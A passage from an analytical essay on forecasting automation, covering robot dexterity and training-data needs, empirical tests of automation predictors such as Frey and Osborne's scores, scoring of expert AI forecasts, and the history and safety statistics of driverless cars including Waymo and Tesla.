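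His sampling argument refutes the popular version of the paradox, in which whatever is hard for people is easy for machines and vice versa. It is weaker against Erdil's version. Erdil claims only that the two kinds of difficulty are weakly related, and explains why some old skills might need better algorithms or far more data. A task that is easy for people still isn't necessarily easy for machines, and a need for skilled movement is still a reason to look for an obstacle. The need to recognise objects is no longer much of a reason by itself. To estimate a date, a forecaster has to look at the particular task, because these criteria don't give one.

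### How much objects, places and materials vary

Narayanan's distinction between closed and open problems applies to physical work as well. A welding robot can repeat one movement because every car body arrives in the same position. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a public debate in May 2025 at which Daniela Rus, the lab's director, said that physics provides good models for controlled settings but that their assumptions fail outside them. She and Russ Tedrake argued that robots should learn from data how to cope with variety. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that cored and sliced apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers had previously had to program. Aude Billard replied that real-world data are scarce and the possible variations infinite,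 so simply collecting more data could produce brittle systems.

Materials that bend or stretch add another kind of variety. Six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, are enough to describe how a wooden block lies on a table. Describing a crumpled towel by a grid of just 100 points would take 300 numbers, three for each point.

Handling towels and T-shirts turned out to be a good task for robots, even though cloth deforms. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who explains that the robot only has to open and close its hands, the camera can see whether it has a good grip, and an error of one to three centimetres does no harm. A task with soft materials may therefore be easier than one with rigid parts that must fit together exactly. Forecasters should ask how precise the work must be as well as whether the material deforms.

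### Touch and force

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has founded several robot companies, thinks touch is the main thing missing from current attempts to teach robots dexterity. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles and drops the matches and takes four times as long, although she can still see and can feel the forces in her muscles.

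Brooks also argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers had already worked out how to record them so that people elsewhere could understand them. Nobody has done the same for touch. Videos of hands at work show where the fingers go but not how hard they press, so he doesn't expect robots to learn dexterity from video alone. One exception he finds promising is an MIT device that attaches a robot hand to a person's own. The person feels forces from the robot's joints while touch sensors record what the robot hand is touching.

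The match videos show that touch helps a person handle small, loose objects, but they show only one woman doing one task, so they can't establish how many jobs need touch. She eventually lit the match without feeling in her fingertips. Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes for investment with the makers of the humanoid robots he criticises.

### Rearranging the surroundings

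Engineers can often avoid the need for dexterity by changing what the robot has to handle. Many warehouse robots lift goods with suction cups instead of fingers. Brooks notes that soft packaging and suction cups have developed together, so suction is now the easiest way for a robot to grab a soft parcel.

Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, recommends starting with jobs where the objects vary but the task and setting barely change. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort parcels at fixed stations in warehouses and postal centres. The machines drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person helps out. Ambi combines learned software with conventional engineering based on geometry and physics, which engineers can test one part at a time.

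Such changes can turn a research problem into an installation cost, which belongs in the break-even inequality. A parcel company can spread that cost over millions of parcels. The cost is much harder to justify when each job is in a different place, or when the owner doesn't want the place changed.

### The robot data gap

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large AI model. Robots must be trained on video paired with the commands that moved the robot, and in August 2025 the largest such data set he knew of held about one year's worth. Developers had taken just under a year to collect it, so he calculates that matching the data behind ChatGPT at that rate would take 100,000 years.

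Goldberg considers three ways to collect robot training data faster and sees problems with all of them. Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, is slow and takes skill. Simulation works well for robots that walk or fly, but simulated friction and contact are too inaccurate for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can mean dropping a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but recovering exact finger movements from it is extremely difficult. He therefore favours putting robots with limited abilities to work and recording what they do, as Ambi did when its machines collected 22 years of data in four years.

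His calculation assumes a constant rate of collection, which did not last. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist said it had 270,000 hours of recordings, about 31 years' worth, and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* includes a section headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". By August 2026 Dyna Robotics (2026) claimed over a million hours, or about 114 years. If the largest data set then doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 years in about ten years.

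Most of the growth comes from recordings of people, not robots. Researchers have to show that robots can learn from these recordings, and Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *EgoScale*. They trained a robot on 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, using software to estimate how the wearers' hands moved. They then gave it a few demonstrations of each test task, usually 100. The tasks included unscrewing a bottle cap, separating a playing card from a deck and transferring liquid with a syringe. With an additional stage of training on matched human and robot recordings, the average success rate was 54% higher than without the human video. The robot did better with each increase in the amount of human video, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours.

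This is evidence against the strongest version of Brooks's argument, because the robot's controller received camera images and joint positions but no touch data. It is weaker evidence about variety, because the testers used an image overlay to put the objects in nearly the same starting positions each time, and the robot's base and torso stayed fixed.

Dyna's results suggest how far more video might go. The newsletter article *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports the company's average scores on 14 tasks:

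| Hours of human video | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% |

Each tenfold increase added 11 points on average. If that trend continued, Goldberg's 100,000 years, or about 880 million hours, would bring the score to roughly 85%. Four results from one company are a poor basis for such a long extrapolation, and the average obscures sudden jumps on individual tasks. The robot could not turn a key in a lockbox at all after 100,000 hours of video, but scored 90% after a million.

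More hours may help mainly because they add variety. *HumanScale* (2026) attributes its gains up to 5,000 hours to a wider range of objects, skills and places, and *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that diversity improves results independently of the amount of video. Thousands of hours from identical kitchens would probably help less than the same number from different ones.

Very little robot data may be enough for a single well-defined job. In April 2026, Generalist reported success rates of 99% on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, with about an hour of robot data for each. These are the company's own results on tasks it selected, and it says other tasks fell short. At that rate, a factory packing 5,000 phones a day would still have about 50 failures a day.

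### Telling missing data from missing methods

If a task lacks only recordings, the remaining question is how much they would cost to collect. But if Brooks is right that robots need a new way to sense and record touch, many dexterous tasks need research that more video can't replace.

A forecaster can test whether a robot's hands and sensors are good enough for a task by asking a skilled person to do the task through the robot, using only the cameras and sensors its controller would have. If the operator succeeds reliably, they are good enough, and developers can concentrate on data and training. Failure is harder to interpret, because the operator's controls may be slow or clumsy. If several operators with good controls keep failing at the same step, such as getting a screw to catch its thread, the robot probably needs better hands or a sense of touch.

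### Fitting a wheel in a factory and at the roadside

Suppose a robot has to fit a wheel to a car and tighten the nuts to the correct torque. In a factory, it works in a fixed cell, an enclosed area that engineers designed around it. At the roadside, it has to replace a punctured wheel wherever the driver stopped.

| Question | Factory cell | Roadside |
|---|---|---|
| How much do objects and places vary? | A few known wheels, and a car in the same position every time | Any make of car, on a slope, in the rain or in the dark |
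| Do materials deform? | Hardly | The tyre is flat and the ground may sink under the jack |
| How much do touch and force matter? | A powered tool measures the torque on clean, new nuts | The robot has to free rusted nuts and feel whether a thread has caught |
| Can engineers rearrange the surroundings? | Completely | Barely, apart from putting out warning cones |
| How much robot data exists? | Little, but the robot needs little | Very little, and it needs examples of many different breakdowns |

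Conventional engineering can automate the factory version, and the cost of the cell is spread over every car that passes through. The complete roadside task probably needs long research, although having a person operate a robot remotely could show how much of the difficulty lies in the robot's hands and sensors. The garage version is in between, because a lift holds the car at a convenient height on a level floor, but the cars are still of every make and some of the nuts are rusty. A breakdown company could avoid the roadside problem by towing each car to a garage with a robot, if the towing and the robot together cost less than sending a mechanic.

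## How well such criteria have predicted automation

A criterion is useful to a forecaster only if it identifies the work that machines later take over. To test one, the forecaster first records a prediction, ideally before anyone knows the result, so that nobody can reinterpret it later. The forecaster then chooses an outcome to measure and checks whether the criterion predicts it better than a simpler method, such as assuming that nothing will change.

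### Choosing an outcome

Researchers have mostly compared predictions with reported automation, employment or measured performance.

Reported automation comes from O*NET, which collects ratings of how automated each job is, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). This measure is the closest of the three to what most forecasts predict, but it depends on what people count as automation. *Predicting Job Automation* (Sampson, 2024) suggests that a worker might once have counted a word processor but now think of it as an ordinary tool. The ratings also leave out work that machines have taken over completely, such as bookings made on travel websites, because the questionnaires cover only work that people still do.

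Employment figures don't depend on anyone's idea of automation, but many other things affect them, so an occupation can grow even as machines take over one of its tasks. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of interpreters and translators in the United States grew by 49% between 2008 and 2018, while machine translation was improving quickly. But Epoch AI describes a study of online translators which found that after Google introduced AI translation for some language pairs in 2016 and 2017, the value of translators' work in those pairs fell by about 30% relative to other pairs. The loss was mainly in routine translation, and creative adaptation did not decline.

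Measured performance is the best evidence on whether a task needs research, because it shows whether a machine can do the task, but it doesn't show whether anybody will pay for the machine.

### Scholl and Hanson's test on 832 jobs

*Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) looked for what best predicted the ratings in 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019.

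Each job's pay, the number of people employed in it and two published scores of vulnerability to automation together explained about 15% of the variation in automation between jobs (an R² of 0.15, where 1 would be perfect prediction). The best 25 of 251 job features from O*NET explained about 55%, and pay, employment and the vulnerability scores added little to these.

The strongest predictor of how automated a job was is whether equipment sets the pace of the work. Hanson writes on Overcoming Bias that jobs also tended to be more automated if they involved repeating the same tasks or took place indoors in controlled conditions, and less automated if they required creative thinking, sensitive hearing or working physically close to other people.

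These predictors stayed the same over the 20 years to 2019. We would expect them to have changed if new AI methods had begun to automate a different kind of work. Scholl and Hanson also found that a job's pay and employment did not change predictably when its automation rating rose, so a researcher who looked only at employment could have missed the automation.

The 55% probably overstates how well the features would work in a forecast. Choosing the best 25 of 251 features can make the fit look better than it would be on new data. Some of the features may also be results of automation. For example, a worker on a bottling line keeps pace with the conveyor because the factory has already automated the surrounding tasks. This feature is good for identifying jobs that machines have already changed, rather than the jobs they will change next, which a forecaster needs to predict.

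### Automating one task can make the next one easier

Average reported automation did not change significantly over the period. But according to Hanson's summary of the paper, *Automation*, job features became more suitable for automation, enough to predict a rise of about a third of a standard deviation. If automation levels follow a bell curve, that would move a job from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. The experts' standards may have drifted, which would explain why their ratings did not rise. Scholl and Hanson couldn't rule this out, and if it happened, automation may have increased greatly.

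Hanson explains the change in job features by comparing automation to settlers crossing a continent. In his account, automating one task makes neighbouring tasks easier to automate. For example, once a conveyor delivers every box to the same spot with its barcode facing up, a much less capable robot can take the boxes off.

Automating one task can make others easier, but the low-hanging-fruit argument treats each task's difficulty as fixed. Suppose there are ten tasks with difficulties from 1 to 10, for an average of 5.5. If a firm automates the easiest, the average of the rest rises to 6, as the argument implies. But if doing so also makes two of the harder tasks easier by three points each, the average falls to about 5.3. Automation could then continue at the same pace, or speed up, without any new research.

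The effect is limited to tasks that are hard to automate because their inputs or surroundings are irregular. For example, a conveyor won't help a machine choose the best argument for a court case. In a comment under his post, Hanson says the process can be uneven and compares it to settlers having to cross a mountain before they reach a good valley. Similarly, a single task that needs long research could delay the automation of easier tasks that depend on it.

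Hanson's account fits the data, but Scholl and Hanson did not test it directly. Their ratings cover whole jobs and don't record which tasks firms automated first. Managers might have standardised the work for other reasons, such as training new staff faster.

In a May 2025 note added to his post *No Recent Automation Revolution*, Hanson wrote that Scholl had told him five more years of data did not change the results much, but he gave no figures. O*NET updates only about 100 jobs in each yearly release, as Sampson explains, so few of the new ratings can have come after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

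### Employment and Frey and Osborne's scores

Several researchers have checked the scores that Frey and Osborne published in 2013. Frey and Osborne worked with machine-learning experts to label 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. They then used these labels and O*NET ratings of their three bottlenecks to score 702 occupations from 0 to 1. They called occupations scoring at least 0.7 "high risk", and these employed 47% of US workers.

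Many people took the 47% as a forecast of job losses, although Frey and Osborne said they were not estimating how many jobs firms would actually automate. The figure also depends heavily on the chosen threshold. In their Melbourne Institute working paper *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) calculated that a threshold of 0.5 would have put 64% of workers at high risk, and a threshold of 0.9 only 31%. A fairer test is whether employment grew more slowly in occupations with high scores than in others.

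Coelli and Borland ran this test on employment growth in 701 occupations from 2013 to 2018. Employment grew by 7.4% in the high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The full scores predicted growth somewhat better. Employment in an occupation with a score of 1 grew by 6.6 percentage points less than in one with a score of 0, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but the scores explained only 2.4% of the variation in growth.

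They then compared Frey and Osborne's scores with the older division of jobs into routine and non-routine, and into manual and cognitive. These four groups explained 8.2% of the variation. Adding the scores raised this to just 8.4%, mainly because they largely repeat the older division. Frey and Osborne rated 81% of routine cognitive employment as high risk, but only 12% of non-routine cognitive employment.

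Coelli and Borland conclude that routineness is the better guide. Their figures support this for routine cognitive jobs, meaning office and sales work, which grew by only about 1%. The other three groups, including routine manual jobs such as factory work, grew by 11 or 12%, so knowing that a manual job was routine would not have helped a forecaster in these five years.

Employment in one high-risk occupation, personal care aides, rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million. This may reflect the demand for care more than whether machines could provide it. Five years is also a short test, because Frey and Osborne had in mind "perhaps a decade or two".

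### Problems with the original labels

Errors in the 70 labels would affect all 702 scores. The experts labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, even though O*NET's task list for them includes interviewing workers and advising management. They also had to assume that large data sets were available, so they ignored the work of collecting the data, which is an important part of many jobs.

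Frey and Osborne expected the need for dexterity and work in cramped spaces, one of their bottlenecks, to protect jobs from automation, yet occupations with more of both received higher risk scores. Coelli and Borland found some evidence that the original expectation was right and the scores were wrong. Employment in the third of jobs that needed the least perception and manipulation grew by 6.3 points less than in the middle third. The third that needed the most did not clearly differ from the middle.

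Frey and Osborne also used their scores to predict two waves of automation separated by a "technological plateau", which is close to the low-hanging-fruit argument. They expected a plateau because most scores were near 0 or 1, with few in the middle. Coelli and Borland think the method produced this pattern, since the experts had split the 70 occupations almost evenly into "yes" and "no" and the model tends to push scores towards the extremes. The pattern is therefore very weak evidence that automation will pause.

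### Predicting levels and predicting change

Sampson compared Frey and Osborne's scores with a model of his own, which predicts less automation in jobs that require creativity and social skill. He used O*NET's automation ratings for 397 jobs, comparing the 2011 database with the 2023 one. On average, about 12 years separated a job's two ratings. He also tested the simplest possible prediction, that a job's future automation depends on how automated it is already:

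| Predictor | Variation in 2023 ratings explained | Variation in the change explained |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's scores | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Sampson's model | 11.5% | 0.1% |
| The job's 2011 rating | 45.9% | 27.1% |

Both models can somewhat distinguish more automated jobs from less automated ones, but neither can predict alone which jobs will become more automated. They predict this slightly better when combined with the 2011 ratings. Among jobs with the same rating in 2011, those with the highest scores from Frey and Osborne ended up about 0.2 points higher on the five-point scale than those with the lowest.

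Unexpectedly, jobs rated as less automated in 2011 tended to gain the most automation afterward. Sampson suggests that firms had already automated the easiest tasks in the highly automated jobs. He also suggests that AI was beginning to affect highly skilled work.

Measurement error could produce the same pattern. Each job's 2011 rating came from an average of about 32 people. If they happened to rate a job too high, the next group would probably rate it lower even if nothing had changed, and the reverse would happen for a job rated too low. Sampson's result is therefore weak evidence for the low-hanging-fruit argument. Ratings also fell in 61% of the jobs. It is hard to believe that American workplaces changed that way between 2011 and 2023, which suggests that people's standards had changed.

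### Occupations that people cited as examples

In a 2022 review, the Bureau of Labor Statistics collected 27 occupations that well-known books and papers had used as examples of jobs at risk from robots and AI. Employment in those occupations grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, slightly more than the 6.6% for all jobs.

Ten of these occupations, including financial advisers and fast-food workers, had seen little effect from earlier computers, and they grew by 13.9%. The other 17, including cashiers and tax preparers, had been exposed to older software and grew by only 2.7%. Telemarketing jobs halved, but the Bureau's researchers mostly blamed "do not call" lists and caller ID, not automation.

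The review gives an idea of how unusual job losses on the scale of Frey and Osborne's 47% would be. For 47% of all jobs to disappear in 20 years, the average occupation would have to shrink by more than a quarter every decade. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15% of occupations shrank that fast, and they accounted for 9% of jobs in 1999. However, the review treats the 47% as a prediction of job losses, and it doesn't test Frey and Osborne's scores for individual occupations.

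The largest declines fit the rules question fairly well. Employment fell by 90% for telephone operators, 80% for word processors and typists, and 66% for data entry keyers. These jobs were largely work that someone could specify in advance, and the technology that replaced them was mostly decades old. A forecaster who looked only at the newest AI would have missed most of these losses.

### Expert forecasts of single tasks

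All these studies are about occupations, but some surveys cover individual tasks. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, machine-learning researchers estimated when 32 milestones would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. The question therefore left out whether anyone would want to pay for it.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked the forecasts of narrow tasks in March 2023. He judged that ten milestones had happened, against the nine that the experts expected by then. He also calculated a Brier score, the average of

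(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts' median forecasts scored 0.21. Levermore calls this fairly good, although it is only a little better than always saying 50%. If the experts had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, they would have scored 0.26, and if they had expected it all correspondingly sooner, 0.29. They were therefore not clearly too optimistic or too pessimistic overall.

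Their errors on single tasks were larger. These milestones had fairly clear dates:

- **Playing Atari games better than professional testers.** The median expert gave this a 50% chance by 2026. AI Impacts' post *Atari early* treats it as having arrived well ahead of that date.
- **Playing Angry Birds at a human level.** The experts gave this a 50% chance within four years, and it had not happened when AI Impacts checked.
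- **Writing a good high-school essay.** The median date was 2026, and language models could do it by about 2023.

AI managed the essay earlier than the experts predicted, which fits the unexpectedly fast progress in language. But the broad type of task doesn't explain the errors, because Atari and Angry Birds are both video games and the experts were wrong about them in opposite directions. Differences in effort might explain them. Leading AI laboratories worked on Atari for years, whereas progress on Angry Birds depended largely on a contest. If no well-funded laboratory seriously tried Angry Birds, the experts may have been right that it was feasible.

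Some results also depend on who is judging. Levermore at first scored the experts at 0.19, then changed his mind about two milestones, playing StarCraft and explaining a machine's moves in a game. Other forecasts are too vague to score. Epoch AI describes a 2018 survey in which researchers thought AI could already do about 20% of tasks and would do about 60% in ten years, though individual answers for the later date ranged from 10% to 100%. The survey didn't define "automatable" or say what the percentages measured, so nobody will be able to score the answers in 2028.

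More recent forecasts seem to have been too cautious. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The 2016 survey showed no such overall bias. Benchmarks measure test performance, though, so an expert could underestimate benchmark progress and still be right about how slowly firms will automate real work.

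### Which criteria have earned trust

A job's current level of automation has been the best predictor, but it mainly predicts that the level won't change. It is a good baseline, and more elaborate criteria should have to improve on it. Regular, repetitive work alongside machines is also a good sign that more automation is possible, partly because earlier automation made the work regular.

The rules question is somewhat reliable for office work, where it predicted slow job growth better than Frey and Osborne's scores did. Their bottlenecks have been weaker predictors. Creativity and social skill are associated with lower automation but did not predict where it would increase, and the evidence on dexterity is limited. Frey and Osborne's combined score adds so little to these simpler measures that a forecaster could leave it out.

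Scores designed for AI have been tested less, and they disagree with each other. When Epoch AI compared several of them across occupations, no score explained more than 8% of the variation in any other. Job advertisements provide some early support for three of them, since firms whose work the scores rated as exposed to AI hired fewer people for exposed roles. None of these tests covers the cost of checking results or the supply of robot data, so only reasoning supports those criteria so far.

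Most of the evidence also predates capable language models. The employment studies stop in 2018 or 2019, and Levermore scored the milestones only three months after ChatGPT's release. Drafting a legal argument isn't repetitive and no equipment sets its pace, so the features that predicted automation from 1999 to 2019 would have marked it as hard to automate. Yet the MIT survey found that language models can often produce a usable draft. For work that consists mostly of text, a direct test of current models is a more reliable guide than any of the older scores.

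## Driving as a test case

Most studies of past automation forecasts cover whole occupations, so they can't show how one hard task went from out of reach to everyday use. Driving has a more detailed record. Within 22 years, economists doubted that computers could drive, executives promised that they would in a few years, and companies began selling rides in driverless cars.

### From the left turn to the paid ride

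In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that computers would struggle with. They applied the rules question, which they had set out with Autor a year earlier. A driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to judge gaps, speeds and what other people are about to do, and Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone writing rules for that.

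The first big test seemed to support them. In March 2004 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, offered $1 million to the first vehicle to cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert by itself. The best one covered just over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's entry won $2 million. In November 2007 six vehicles finished a third contest on the streets of a closed air base, where they had to obey traffic laws and share the road with other cars.

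Google started its own project in 2009 and hired several engineers from these races. In October 2010 it announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads, with a person at the wheel ready to take over. Six years after the book came out, the left turn looked like a bad example of a task that is hard to automate.

The forecasts then became too optimistic, and none of the following four came true on time. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a taxi without a steering wheel by 2021, and Lyft's president expected self-driving cars to provide most of its rides by the same year. Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017.

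Google's project, by then called Waymo, began charging for rides near Phoenix in December 2018, mostly with its own staff still at the wheel. It opened driverless rides to the public there in October 2020. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026), its driverless rides began in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2024.

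A public driverless service therefore arrived 16 years after the first desert race and 11 years after Google's project began. Google spent about $1.1 billion between 2009 and 2015, according to court documents. General Motors put more than $10 billion into Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, before giving up on the service in December 2024. Many other companies also spent money on the research, so its full cost was much higher.

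Levy and Murnane were wrong if they meant that computers would never drive. But a forecaster who read their book and predicted no driverless taxis for ten years would have been right, and more accurate than the executives of 2016.

### Why the early demonstrations misled

Most driving consists of keeping to a lane, following other cars and stopping at lights. Google's cars could do this for long stretches by 2010, and passengers could see that they did it well. The remaining work was to handle a very large number of situations that each came up very rarely.

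Suppose a car handles every common situation perfectly but fails in 1,000 unusual ones, each of which occurs once in ten million miles. It would fail about once every 10,000 miles, so it would complete a 100-mile demonstration without a mistake 99 times out of 100. A fleet of these cars driving 33 million miles, the distance Waymo's fleet now covers in California in three months, would fail about 3,300 times.

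The developers would also take a long time to discover the problems. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, according to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND. At the rates in this example, the cars would have encountered only about 120 of the 1,000 situations, and fixing any one of them would have prevented a thousandth of the failures.

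The numbers in the example are invented, but Waymo's recent failures fit the pattern. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo cars drove into flooded streets, passed school buses with their red lights flashing, and shut down during a power cut. In November 2026 three cars entered a closed construction area on a freeway near San Francisco. Another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

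A Waymo car was following a police officer's directions at a junction when something briefly hid the officer from view, and the car had a collision. This led to one of the two recalls reported in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The situation is so specific that anyone designing a test would be unlikely to include it.

### How much error driving tolerates

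A single error rate isn't enough to set the quality bar for driving, because some errors matter far more than others. Here are two rates for Waymo in California in the third quarter of 2026, from Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, and two for American drivers in 2013, from Kalra and Paddock:

| Event | Average distance between events |
|---|---|
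| A Waymo car stops and gets remote help | about 200 miles |
| A Waymo car touches something, however lightly | about 165,000 miles |
| A crash involving human drivers injures someone | 1.3 million miles |
| A crash involving human drivers kills someone | 92 million miles |

Waymo's cars stop for help more than 400,000 times as often as human drivers kill someone. The service still works because a stop usually causes only a short delay. If a system can detect that it can't cope and can stop safely, an otherwise dangerous error becomes a minor one. Stopping is much less safe on a freeway, which may be one reason Waymo didn't offer freeway rides until 2025.

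A forecaster should ask how serious each kind of error would be and whether the machine can stop before making it. A task that can be paused often may be ready for automation long before a machine can do it without help, if someone is available to step in.

Tolerance also depends on the public. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that allowing the cars onto roads early might make them as good as the average driver sooner and save more lives overall, but that public anger over a crash could stop the industry. Cruise is the closest example so far. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked into its path, and California suspended Cruise's permit the same month. Fourteen months later General Motors ended the service, blaming the time and money it would take to expand.

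### How many miles it takes to prove a car safe

Suppose the chance of a fatal crash is the same in every mile, and call it λ. The probability of driving n miles without one is

(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn)

The 95% upper bound is the value of λ that would make such a clean record only 5% likely. Setting e^(−λn) to 0.05 gives

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

A developer needs about 300 million miles of driving without a death to show that its car kills no more than one person per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock used the slightly higher American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. They calculated that 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

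One death raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need 470 million miles. Two deaths raise it to 6.3/n, which would require 630 million miles. These counts should include deaths in crashes that were somebody else's fault, because the figures for human drivers do.

Measuring the death rate is harder than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

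A stricter quality bar also requires more miles. In the figures Kalra and Paddock cite, alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. Without those crashes, the human rate would be about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that a self-driving car is at least as safe as a sober driver would then take roughly 470 million miles with no deaths.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo avoided this problem by starting in a few places and driving most of its miles with customers. By September 2026, it was about 200 million driverless miles ahead of Tesla, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. That is short of 300 million, but Waymo could drive another 100 million in about nine months in California alone.

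The formula assumes that nothing changes during those miles. Lorenzo Strigini points out that the RAND calculation treats both the system and the way people use it as fixed, in a mailing-list post quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). But Waymo keeps updating its software, introduced a new vehicle in 2026, and has added freeways and new cities. A hundred million miles on the streets of Phoenix are little evidence of how its cars behave in a closed freeway lane.

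Injuries are common enough to measure much sooner. Showing that a car injures people no more often than human drivers do takes about four million miles without an injury. The Straits Times reports that Waymo says its technology drastically reduces injury-causing crashes and does better than comparable human drivers. Over 200 million miles, a large difference is very unlikely to be luck. Part of the difference could still come from the comparison, since Waymo chooses where its cars drive and which human drivers to compare them with.

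### Waymo's service in late 2026

One of the November recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's cars (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company operates in 15 American metropolitan areas. According to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, it provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times as many as in May 2024.

According to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Waymo plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. The fleet grew by only about 500 cars between mid-October and late November, so Waymo will almost certainly miss the 2026 target.

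California requires the most detailed reports. Hubbard's summary gives 4.08 million rides for the third quarter, slightly fewer than in the second, though September set a record of about 357,000 rides a week. Waymo reported 201 collisions in 33.3 million miles, down from 291 the previous quarter, even though its cars drove 18% further. The Los Angeles Times found that around 80% of this year's crashes in Los Angeles County caused no apparent injuries and fewer than 1% caused a suspected serious injury.

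Remote staff helped Waymo's cars 161,824 times, or about four times for every 100 rides, but this count includes stops by cars with no rider. Whether Waymo has automated taxi driving therefore depends on how much human help the task description allows. It has done so in parts of 15 metropolitan areas if a remote worker may step in every 200 miles or so, but nowhere if no help is allowed.

The cars had no rider for 47.9% of their miles in California, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. If every mile costs the same to drive, this raised the cost per passenger mile by about 13%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that some of the empty miles may have been preparation for new areas, or that a freeway shutdown earlier in the year left the cars badly distributed. Human taxi drivers also spend part of the day without a passenger, and filling empty cars doesn't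 require research.

### Tesla and driverless trucks

Tesla began carrying passengers without a safety monitor in 2026 and is far behind Waymo in miles. Its first safety report covers about 3.1 million driverless miles up to mid-October, with no injuries. Two thirds of those miles were in Austin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*. The count excludes the San Francisco area, where Tesla must still have a driver in the car.

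By the 3/n formula, little can be concluded from Tesla's 3.1 million miles without an injury. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have injured about 2.4 people over that distance, so cars only as safe as the average driver would still have a 9% chance of injuring no one. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance, and at that rate, cars no safer than human drivers would be extremely unlikely to have none. City streets do have more crashes per mile than the national average, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on which benchmark is right.

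The cars also do an easier version of the task. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* describes a service restricted to low-speed streets and car parks. Across 43 crash reports for Tesla's robotaxis, the median speed just before the crash was one mile an hour. In November the Texas register of driverless cars listed 1,507 vehicles for Tesla and 1,321 for Waymo, but Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* notes that a registered car may not be carrying riders.

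Driverless trucks started later, although motorways have no pedestrians or left turns. Aurora, an American company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. Within weeks, it put a person back in the driver's seat as an observer at the request of the truck's manufacturer. The most serious errors do more harm with a loaded truck than with a car, because the truck takes much longer to stop and does more damage if it hits something. Stopping in the road is also a worse way to respond when something goes wrong.

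### What was research and what is now cost

In 2004 nobody knew how to make a computer reliably recognise everything on a city street or predict what other road users would do. Money alone could not have produced a driverless taxi, so the task was research-bound. In late 2026 the obstacles are much more mixed:

| Part of the problem | What remains |
|---|---|
| Perceiving the road and other road users | Known methods work well on most city streets |
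| Predicting what people will do | Mistakes in unusual cases |
| Rare events | Closed freeway lanes, hand signals, school buses and others nobody has met yet |
| Vehicles and sensors | A price per car |
| Mapping and local tests | A cost per city |
| Permits | Negotiation with states, cities and airports |
| Depots, charging, cleaning and remote help | Running costs |

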